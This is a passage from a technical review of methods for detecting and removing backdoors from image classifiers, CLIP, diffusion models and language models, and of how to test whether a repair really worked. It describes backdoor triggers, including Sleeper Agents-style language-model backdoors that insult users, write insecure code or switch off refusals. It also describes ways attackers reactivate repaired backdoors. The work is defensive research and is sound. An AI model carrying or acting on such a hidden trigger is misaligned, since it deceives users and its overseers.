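For a single step of plain gradient descent, subtracting the fine-tuning change is the same as gradient ascent. Fine-tuning moves the weights by −η∇L, so subtracting α times that change moves them by +αη∇L. Over many steps the two methods differ, because gradient ascent keeps raising a loss that has no upper limit, whereas TBAR's fine-tuning lowers a loss that can't fall below zero, and the defender decides afterwards how much of the change to subtract.

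The method works only if the change in weights affects the backdoor and little else. Results got worse when the researchers mixed clean images into the fine-tuning set, presumably because the subtracted change then also included ordinary knowledge.

When the trigger is unknown, the TBAR researchers reconstruct it with DECREE, a method by Feng and colleagues (2023). DECREE searches for a small mask and pattern that give nearly the same embedding to every image stamped with them. It doesn't need a candidate label, and the defender finds the target afterwards by checking which ImageNet class the model assigns to the stamped images.

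The next table compares the true trigger with the DECREE trigger on two sizes of CLIP. Each cell gives the ASR and then clean accuracy, in per cent:

| Model and attack | Before repair | Ascent, true trigger | TBAR, true trigger | Ascent, DECREE trigger | TBAR, DECREE trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNets | 84.48, 61.69 | 7.95, 59.89 | 0.38, 59.28 | 8.30, 60.41 | 0.33, 60.29 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 99.67, 61.39 | 0.01, 59.92 | 0.09, 60.46 | 76.40, 56.92 | 0.90, 55.56 |
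| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 93.12, 61.32 | 0.04, 58.71 | 0.05, 60.14 | 35.67, 60.22 | 0.64, 56.85 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNets | 99.93, 74.89 | 0.00, 74.08 | 0.14, 74.16 | 49.32, 74.38 | 15.28, 74.26 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 99.94, 74.76 | 0.00, 73.42 | 0.19, 74.25 | 99.93, 74.75 | 1.20, 73.68 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 99.80, 74.76 | 0.02, 73.17 | 0.19, 74.08 | 0.00, 74.12 | 0.00, 74.42 |

TBAR and gradient ascent perform about equally well with the true trigger, but their results differ with the DECREE trigger. On the smaller model, TBAR still removed all three backdoors, although clean accuracy for Blended and WaNet was three to five points lower than with the true trigger. Gradient ascent left two of the three backdoors largely or partly in place.

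The larger model kept its accuracy better, but TBAR left BadNets, the simplest of the three attacks, with a 15.28% success rate. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, reduced BadNets' success rate to 1.38% but lowered accuracy by about six points.

TBAR succeeds with a reconstructed trigger partly because of its stopping rule. The researchers noticed that the true trigger's ASR kept falling after the DECREE trigger had stopped working, so stopping at that point would often be too early. They instead keep raising α, typically for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy drops below a limit.

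### When DECREE misses the trigger or the target

TBAR has no result for BadCLIP with a reconstructed trigger, because DECREE doesn't detect that backdoor. With the true patch, TBAR cut the attack success rate (ASR) on the larger model from 99.97% to 0.14%, so its repair step can work on BadCLIP if it has a usable trigger. InverTune found such a trigger and lowered the ASR on ViT-B/32 from 99.23% to 0.17%. It may have succeeded where DECREE failed because its search starts from a suspected target caption, whereas DECREE looks only for a small pattern that makes embeddings alike. Running TBAR on InverTune's triggers would be a simple way to check whether TBAR can remove BadCLIP with a reconstructed trigger.

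DECREE's margin was also smaller for WaNet. The mask it found had a norm of about 22,200 in a clean ViT-B/32 model, compared with 3,200 for BadNets and 13,900 for WaNet. The gap for WaNet is well short of the order of magnitude that the paper claims for backdoored models in general.

With the SIG attack, the reconstructed pattern made the backdoored model label every image "television", although the target was "banana". The pattern had the same effect on the original CLIP, so it was exploiting a bias the model already had. The researchers recovered the target by picking the label whose score on stamped images was most increased in the backdoored model compared with the original. This requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender may have for a public model like CLIP but usually lacks otherwise. After this correction, TBAR reduced the ASR from 99.01% to 5.43%. Gradient ascent did slightly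 better here, reducing it to 3.01% with clean accuracy a point higher.

Getting the target label wrong may matter less if the trigger is right. The researchers computed a weight change from an ImageNet model and subtracted it from a model trained on a different dataset, SUN397. The second model's backdoor used the same kind of trigger but a different target label. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 1% for BadNets and from nearly 100% to 5% for Blended, though clean accuracy fell by 12 points for Blended. Both models came from the same pre-trained CLIP and both tests used the attackers' own triggers, so a defender can't count on the same result with a reconstructed trigger.

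Accuracy on one dataset is also too narrow a measure of the damage a repair does to a general-purpose model. On CIFAR-100, which wasn't used in the repair, CleanCLIP lowered the Blended model's accuracy from 64.7% to 52.3%, while it was 64.9% after TBAR.

### CLIP-Inspector: the best-controlled repair

In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP to her own classes. The company leaves CLIP's two networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the text used for every class based on each image. A dishonest company can hide the backdoor in this small network. The trigger then changes the captions' embeddings while hardly changing the image's.

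For each candidate class, the search optimizes one perturbation to raise the class's score as far as possible above the highest competing score, without changing any colour value by more than 4/255. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the customer's classes and takes 32 steps per class. A class is suspicious if its perturbation works on many images and the loss is unusually low.

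The method correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. Scanning 50 classes took it less than an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours and Pixel took eight, and both did far worse. However, the 50 candidates always included the true target, so the method didn't have to search an open-ended vocabulary for it.

For the repair, the defender needs labelled images. She adds the perturbation for the most suspicious class and fine-tunes the model on the correct labels. Jindal and colleagues compared this with three controls: clean images alone, images with random noise, and images with a perturbation that the same search had found for a different class. The ASR after each, averaged over ten datasets and in per cent, was:

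| Attack | Before repair | Clean images | Random noise | Wrong class | Suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (prompt-tuning) | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| The same, adapted to evade the search | 64.1 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |

(This BadCLIP is a different attack from the one in the InverTune and TBAR experiments. The two papers happened to choose the same name. SIBA changes about 3% of the pixels, each by a small amount.)

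Average clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% in every column. The wrong-class perturbations helped, perhaps because they share some features with the trigger or produce larger losses than clean images. But only the suspected class's perturbation brought the ASR below 10%, except on SIBA, which almost any fine-tuning removed. Earlier comparisons could not separate the benefit of a correct target from that of difficult images in general. This comparison kept the search, perturbation size and labels the same, and the choice of class made most of the difference.

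The perturbation did not have to look like the trigger for the repair to work. The Blended trigger changes some colour values by at least 40/255, ten times the largest change the search allowed, and the repair still removed the backdoor.

In the adapted attack, the attacker also trains the model on correctly labeled inputs that contain slightly altered triggers, much as WaNet does, so that only the exact trigger works. The trigger search still detected eight of ten such models. The added training also cut the attack's success rate by a third, even before any repair.

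These repairs were made to a small network attached to CLIP. Jindal and colleagues planted three Blended-style backdoors in CLIP's image network itself. Their search detected all three, but they don't report repairing those models.

### SANDE: a soft prompt instead of a trigger

A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. Embeddings, unlike tokens, can be varied smoothly, so the defender can adjust them by gradient descent. She places a short sequence of these adjustable embeddings, called a soft prompt, in front of the text. The soft prompt doesn't have to match real words.

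Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, use a soft prompt as a stand-in for the trigger. Their method, SANDE, has the same structure as Neural Cleanse. With the model frozen, they look for the soft prompt p that minimises

−log Pr(r | p, x)

averaged over clean prompts x, where r is the attacker's response. They then freeze p and fine-tune the model to minimise

−log Pr(y | p, x)

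where y is the proper reply to x. The response r takes the place of the target label, and y takes the place of the correct one.

The defender has to know r, or at least how it begins. Li and colleagues argue that someone will notice a backdoored model's strange replies even if nobody can tell what caused them. That is reasonable if the reply is an insult, but less so if it is subtly insecure code. They describe one version, SANDE-P, as needing no information about the backdoor, but it still uses the first token of the response.

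They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. The trigger was the phrase "Current year 2023", which made the models say "You are stupid". The defender had 10,000 clean examples from the dataset used in the attack. The ASR, in per cent, was:

| Model and dataset | Before repair | Clean examples only | SANDE-P | SANDE | True trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 99.98 | 99.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
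| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 99.97 | 94.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen1.5, Alpaca | 100.00 | 99.88 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5, OpenOrca | 99.99 | 96.47 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Clean examples did almost nothing, so the soft prompt clearly contributed. It might not have helped, because a soft prompt can probably make a clean model say "You are stupid" too, just as a large enough patch can give any image any label. A prompt trained to produce an unrelated phrase would be a useful control, like the wrong-class perturbations in *CLIP-Inspector*.

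Unlearning the soft prompt generally harmed the models' other abilities more than unlearning the true trigger did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unlearning the true trigger changed scores by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. SANDE lowered them by 0.2 to 2.8 points and SANDE-P by 2.1 to 4.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned prompts are less effective than the original trigger.

SANDE also worked when the model chose at random among several insults, and with four other pairs of triggers and responses, for which the ASR was at most 1.35%. All these responses are short, fixed phrases. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the experiments as using the attack configuration from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. SANDE's tests use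 that paper's idea of a year as the trigger, but a fixed insult is much easier to specify and count than a vulnerability in a program.

### BEEAR: a shift in the middle of the model

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, drop the requirement to know the attacker's response. They study safety backdoors, which make a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply when the trigger is present. In the backdoored models they examined, the trigger shifted the ninth-layer activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt, so they look for one shift δ, shared by all prompts, instead of a sequence of words.

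The defender adds δ to the activations of the last few tokens at a chosen layer and minimises

ℓ(bad reply) − ℓ(safe reply)

over a set of harmful requests. The bad reply can be as short as the word "Sure", and the safe reply is a refusal. She then holds δ fixed and trains the model to refuse despite the shift, while also training on ordinary questions to keep it useful. She repeats both steps until the model's performance on held-out questions settles.

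This resembles the feature shift of Iwahana and colleagues, except that BEEAR recomputes the shift as the model changes.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models, with triggers of 2 to 60 tokens at the beginning of the prompt, the end or both. Attackers had planted two of the backdoors by corrupting the human feedback used in training, and BEEAR reduced their success rate from over 95% to below 1%. On a model with a copy of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, the rate fell from 47% to zero. Zeng and colleagues report no loss of usefulness.

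The δ that BEEAR finds may be a general direction that switches refusals off, rather than one specific to the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar directions that control whether ordinary models refuse. Training against such a direction would still disable a backdoor that works through it, which seems to have happened here. It would do nothing about a backdoor whose behaviour the defender didn't think to include in her examples. She can try every label of an image classifier, but she can't list every harmful thing a language model might write.

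Neither SANDE nor BEEAR recovers the actual words of the trigger, which is a separate task. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best entries in a recent competition to find triggers in language models relied on comparing several models built from the same base, and the organizers of other contests have told entrants how long the trigger is and where it goes. Success in such a contest shows that a method can detect triggers, but showing that it can repair the model requires retraining the model on the recovered words and testing the true trigger again.

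### Diffusion models: a trigger in the noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In the best-studied backdoors, the attacker adds a fixed pattern to the starting noise, and the model produces a picture the attacker chose.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs that pattern without knowing the picture. The attack works only if the pattern's effect on the noise persists from one step to the next, so the search looks for a pattern that, when added to the starting noise, shifts the model's output by a fixed multiple of that pattern. To repair the model, the defender trains it to respond to noise with the pattern as it does to noise without it, and also trains it on ordinary pictures. TICU likewise trains for agreement with and without the trigger, which suits a model whose outputs have no correct labels.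 An and colleagues report that their method almost eliminated the backdoors they tested.

*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also reconstructs the pattern, but uses it to detect suspicious starting noise and backdoored models. A better reconstruction could help a repair like Elijah's, but TERD's detection results alone can't show that it would.

Both searches look for a pattern in the noise. Text-to-image systems can also have backdoors triggered by a word in the user's prompt, and searching the noise is unsuited to finding those.

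### From classifiers to larger models

The basic method works on all three kinds of model. Finding a substitute trigger that activates the backdoor, then training the model to respond to it harmlessly, removed backdoors that remained after training on clean data. The substitute can be a pattern in an image, a soft prompt or a shift in the activations, and the harmless response doesn't have to be a label.

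Identifying the backdoor's target is harder to transfer to these models. Instead of scanning all labels, each method relies on some prior knowledge or assumption about the attack. InverTune and CLIP-Inspector choose the target from a list that someone has to supply, SANDE needs part of the triggered response, and BEEAR needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. Elijah avoids having to identify the target by exploiting how a particular family of attacks works.

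The largest language models in the SANDE and BEEAR experiments have about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers planted most of the backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. These results are weak evidence about whether the methods would remove a backdoor that enters during pre-training of a much larger model, or one that makes an agent misbehave only after many steps of a task. Removal could work better or worse on larger models, since the larger CLIP model lost less accuracy under TBAR but kept more of its BadNets backdoor when the trigger was reconstructed. Repeating SANDE and BEEAR on several sizes of one model family, with the same backdoor and a control trained on clean data, would show which effect is stronger for language models.

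## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

To test a repair on CIFAR-10, researchers usually measure the true trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on the 9,000 held-out images outside the target class. If none of them receives the target label, the true rate is very probably below 0.04% (after zero successes in n trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n). This limit applies only to the trigger tested, at the strength and position the attacker chose.

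A low ASR does not by itself establish that variants of the trigger fail too, that the repair erased the link between trigger and target label inside the model, or that the backdoor will not return after further training, though people often infer these things from it. A repaired model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, if a repair changes only the final layer, the earlier layers still respond to the trigger as before, and a few more updates to the final layer could restore the backdoor.

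### Other patterns on repaired models

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues looked for "alternative triggers" that still work after a repair. These are small changes to individual images that produce the target label and shift the model's features in the same direction as the true trigger does.

In one experiment, a defender who knew the true trigger fine-tuned each model for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. This mostly preserved clean accuracy and brought the true trigger's attack success rate close to chance, except in the Input-Aware models, where part of the backdoor survived. Alternative triggers often still worked, including some that the researchers had made before the fine-tuning.

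They also tested two repairs that don't need a trigger: BAN, which fine-tunes the model while noise disturbs its neurons, and NAD, which uses a clean model as a teacher. The results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Backdoor | After BAN: true trigger, alternative triggers | After NAD: true trigger, alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73, 80.88 | 8.92, 63.38 |
| WaNet | 8.58, 81.96 | 10.37, 68.06 |
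| Blended | 9.44, 87.48 | 7.86, 79.11 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13, 74.22 | 10.43, 85.02 |

The clean models in the same paper had an ASR of about 10%, so the true trigger had lost its effect in nearly all of these repaired models. (The paper's introduction puts the success of alternative triggers after repair above 90%, which none of these eight figures reaches.)

### Would a clean model pass the same test?

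Abad and colleagues did not run this search or their targeted attacks on a clean model, so the figures could reflect either a surviving backdoor or ordinary vulnerability. They tested their clean models only with the original triggers. The clean teacher they trained for NAD could also have served as a control.

The control matters because the search may change images a lot. In the main experiments, each colour value could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its full range. The default limit was 8/255, and the paper doesn't state which limit applied to the repaired models.

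Abad and colleagues argue that the shared feature direction separates alternative triggers from ordinary adversarial examples. But they measure the features just before the final layer, where they find that moving along the trigger's direction mainly raises the target label's score. Any change that makes the model predict the target label has to raise that score relative to the others, so it will tend to move the features in a similar direction whether or not it uses the backdoor. Real images of the target class might also align with the trigger's direction, which would be simple to measure.

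The calculation also scales the direction to a length of one, however little the trigger moves the features. If the researchers recomputed the direction after a successful repair, it could be mostly noise.

Each alternative trigger is also made for a single image. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single pattern that worked across images and models, but they leave finding one to future work. Qiao and colleagues found patches that work on many images, but in unrepaired models. So far, the experiments show that the target label can still be easy to reach when the ASR is low, but not that the planted backdoor is the reason.

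### Does the backdoor return after brief retraining?

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test that does include clean models. They trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the true trigger and the target label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as in the original attack, so fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. A clean model learned very little from so few examples. If a repaired model responds to the trigger again after the same training, it has probably kept something that makes relearning easy.

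The backdoor returned quickly after all five repairs tested, which included BTI-DBF, I-BAU and the trigger-free method of Zhu, Wei and colleagues. The attack success rate rose by an average of about 82 points after ANP, a pruning method, and about 85 points after FST, a fine-tuning method.

The backdoor did not return in models that had unlearned the true trigger. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and 5% poisoning, their average ASR was 1.34% after repair and 2.22% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 0.88% after retraining. Unlearning can therefore last when the trigger is right. The difference between these results and BTI-DBF's is evidence that reconstruction quality matters even when the ASR after repair is low, although BTI-DBF's training procedure also differs in other ways.

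To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of models whose weights were mixtures of the backdoored and repaired models' weights. For example, if a weight is 2.0 in the backdoored model and 1.0 in the repaired one, it is 1.5 in an equal mixture. After unlearning with the true trigger, the ASR stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other repairs, it had typically passed 20% when about half the mixture did. Min and colleagues conclude that the other repairs stop too close to the original model, so a little training in the wrong direction is enough to undo them.

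Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), fine-tunes the model on clean images and on BTI-DBF's altered images. At each step it shifts the weights partway back towards the backdoored model, computes the update there and applies it to the unshifted weights. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the altered images produce a larger loss and update. After retraining, the average ASR was 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. The repair had reduced clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

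On CIFAR-10, the size of the shift ranged from 0.5 for the Blended attack to 0.9 for BadNets. A defender doesn't know which attack she faces, but Min and colleagues suggest choosing the largest shift that keeps clean accuracy above a minimum she sets.

A clean model is a good control for how easily a network learns the trigger from scratch, but it hasn't gone through a repair. Another useful control would be to train the repaired model on a few images with a new, unrelated trigger. If it learned the new trigger as quickly as the old one, fast relearning would be weak evidence that the original backdoor remained.

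Retraining with triggered images also requires someone to put them into the new training data. That could happen if a user fine-tunes the model on pictures collected from the web, but an attacker who can do this might plant a new backdoor anyway. Training on clean images is a more common risk, and it can also restore a backdoor, as it did in the VGG-16 model that Hsieh and colleagues edited.

### Reactivation without changing the model

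Min and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could revive the backdoor without retraining the model. They trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images so that the repaired model would give the same outputs as its retrained version.

In their first attempt, the changes also fooled clean models. They therefore added a penalty for fooling a model that had unlearned the true trigger, using that model as a substitute for a clean one. With this penalty, the changes raised the ASR on repaired models by 66.13 points on average but had little effect on clean models. Changes made for one repair had an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired by other methods.

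The first attempt shows that ordinary vulnerability can easily look like a surviving backdoor in this kind of test. The penalty helps, but it also favours changes that affect one model and not another, and such changes might exist for two clean models as well. The changes rarely affected images without the trigger, but this doesn't prove that the repaired model still detects the trigger. The added network receives the whole image, so it could detect the trigger itself and make a strong change only when it is present.

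### A definition of complete unlearning

The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues on catastrophic forgetting defines complete unlearning by comparison with a model f_c that has learned only the clean task. If f_u is the repaired model, they measure the difference on a set of images X as

Δ(X) = Σ ‖f_u(x) − f_c(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the images in X. Unlearning is complete if Δ is zero both for clean images and for images with the attacker's trigger.

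This definition is stricter than either ASR or robust accuracy. Suppose a clean model, given a stop sign with the white square, assigns 90% probability to "stop sign" and 1% to the target label, "speed limit". A repaired model that assigns 60% and 35% still classifies the image correctly, so it passes on both of the usual measures. It fails the definition because the trigger still raises the target label's probability.

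No real repair will make a backdoored model agree exactly with a clean one, since two clean models trained from different random starting points also disagree a little. A practical test would check whether the repaired model differs from a clean model more than two clean models differ from each other.

The definition also covers only the model's outputs on clean images and on images with the attacker's trigger. A model could meet it and still respond to other patterns or relearn the backdoor quickly. Zhu and colleagues use retraining to judge whether unlearning is complete, but their definition does not include retraining.

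They then derive what a complete repair must do to the weights, using an approximation in which the outputs change linearly with them. If θ_c, θ_b and θ_u are the weights of the clean, backdoored and repaired models, they conclude that

θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c)

which means that the repair exactly reverses the change made by the backdoor. This is sufficient but not necessary, as they claim. In the linear approximation, the outputs match on a triggered image whenever g·(θ_u − θ_c) = 0, where g is the slope of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose g is (1, 0) and the backdoor moved the weights by (3, 0). A repair of (−3, 0) meets the condition, and so does (−3, 5). Only the exact reversal gives back the clean model itself, along with its resistance to retraining.

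### How BTI-DBF and BI-BAU compare

Zhu and colleagues used this analysis to design a repair called blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU). It fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Additional terms in the training objective make the examples resemble triggered images in feature space and push the weights away from those of the backdoored model, while protecting weights that matter for clean images.

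They compared it with BTI-DBF and with unlearning the true trigger, then retrained each repaired model on one to five triggered images and about ten clean ones. Refool, which is new here, uses reflections as its trigger, and Adap-Patch is the patch version of Adap-Blended. Each cell gives the ASR after repair and then after retraining, on CIFAR-10 and in per cent:

| Attack | True trigger | BTI-DBF | BI-BAU, target unknown |
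|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.10, 0.00 | 5.40, 88.60 | 2.70, 3.60 |
| Blended | 0.00, 0.00 | 82.60, 96.50 | 0.10, 4.30 |
| WaNet | 0.30, 0.10 | 8.00, 97.70 | 1.30, 12.80 |
| Refool | 2.60, 70.80 | 20.60, 88.70 | 1.40, 11.60 |
| Input-Aware | 1.00, 0.80 | 3.80, 29.10 | 3.80, 7.00 |
| SSBA | 0.00, 26.10 | 1.80, 2.30 | 2.10, 7.00 |
| SIG | 0.00, 0.00 | 83.26, 92.86 | 0.46, 33.77 |
| Narcissus | 0.48, 2.60 | 1.44, 95.42 | 9.86, 20.92 |
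| Adap-Blended | 0.00, 0.00 | 30.40, 61.20 | 2.50, 4.90 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.00, 0.00 | 16.80, 31.00 | 14.90, 19.00 |

BTI-DBF's repair had not removed the Blended and SIG backdoors, so those rows provide little evidence about whether backdoors return. The BadNets, WaNet and Narcissus rows are more informative. The ASR after repair was below 10% for all three, which most papers would count as a success, but a handful of triggered images raised it to between 88% and 98%. On Tiny ImageNet, BTI-DBF's average ASR rose from 2.44% to 75.95%. On GTSRB, the ASR stayed below 1% for BadNets and Blended but rose from 10.37% to 99.84% for WaNet.

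Some of the paper's BTI-DBF figures are inconsistent. Another of its tables gives an ASR of 5.60% instead of 82.60% for Blended after repair. Two runs could differ this much if the search sometimes misses the trigger, and results in earlier papers also conflict for BTI-DBF on Blended. The text also gives BTI-DBF an ASR of 80.88% on Narcissus, but the table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse.

Even unlearning with the true trigger didn't always remove the backdoor permanently. The backdoor returned in the Refool model (70.80%) and partly in the SSBA model (26.10%), and on Tiny ImageNet the Blended backdoor returned to 42.30%. This qualifies Min and colleagues' result, though they did not report on Refool. Perhaps Refool is just easy to learn from a few images. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resist retraining, but they include no figures for clean models in their tables.

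BI-BAU did much better than BTI-DBF after retraining, but it didn't fully remove every backdoor either. The version that isn't given the target label left an average ASR of 31.91% after retraining on Tiny ImageNet, including 96.72% for SIG. It also lowered average clean accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues used different settings for the attacks that are hardest to separate from the clean task, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

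PAM did worse here than in its original tests. Its BadNets model had an ASR of 58.10% after retraining, compared with 3.90% or less in Min and colleagues' ResNet-18 models. The two groups trained and retrained their models differently, so an ASR after retraining means little without the training and retraining settings.

Part of BI-BAU's advantage seems to come from moving away from the backdoored model. Averaged over four attacks, plain adversarial training left an attack success rate of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retraining. Adding the terms that imitate the trigger's features and push the weights away lowered these rates to 3.00% and 6.82%. This fits Min and colleagues' explanation, but the experiment added both terms together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

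### Do the neurons reveal a surviving backdoor?

Zhu and colleagues also measured neuron responses in the repaired models, using the backdoor existence coefficient. They selected neurons that respond strongly to the true trigger and compared their responses to triggered images in the repaired and backdoored models. On the original scale, a backdoored model scores 1 and a clean one scores 0.

The paper rescales these scores, so a clean model gets about 0.12. On the original scale, the BadNets models score about 0.07 after BI-BAU, 0.09 after BTI-DBF and 0.11 after Shared Adversarial Unlearning. All three look almost clean, but retraining raised the ASR to 3.60%, 88.60% and 96.90%, respectively. If these are the same models, the measure failed to distinguish the one lasting repair from the other two.

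One possible reason is that the measure averages over many neurons and the last ten convolutional layers, while relearning may need only a small remaining difference. The measure also describes the model's current responses, not how easily training can change them. A low score therefore can't replace the retraining test.

### Tests that a repair claim should pass

These results suggest five tests for anyone who claims that a repair has removed a backdoor:

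1. Measure both ASR and robust accuracy with the true trigger, and compare them with a clean model on the same images. The clean model shows how many errors come from the trigger hiding part of the picture.
2. Try variants that work on many images, such as moved, recoloured or weaker copies of the trigger. Search the repaired model for new triggers from several starting points, and run the same search on a clean model.
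3. If the test changes each image separately, state the size limit and apply the same attack to a clean model.
4. Retrain the repaired model briefly, once on clean images alone and once with a few triggered images. Give a clean model the same training, and teach the repaired model an unrelated trigger for comparison.
5. Choose the repair's settings without using the true trigger's ASR, keep them fixed across attacks and report several random seeds.

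A model that passes all five tests could still have a backdoor that they missed, but its low ASR would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor is gone.

Most of these tests need the true trigger or a clean model, and a defender with one suspect model has neither. She can search the repaired model for triggers, then fine-tune a copy on clean images and search that too. If either search finds a small, effective pattern for the old target label, she has reason to distrust the repair. Finding none doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the search may have failed again.
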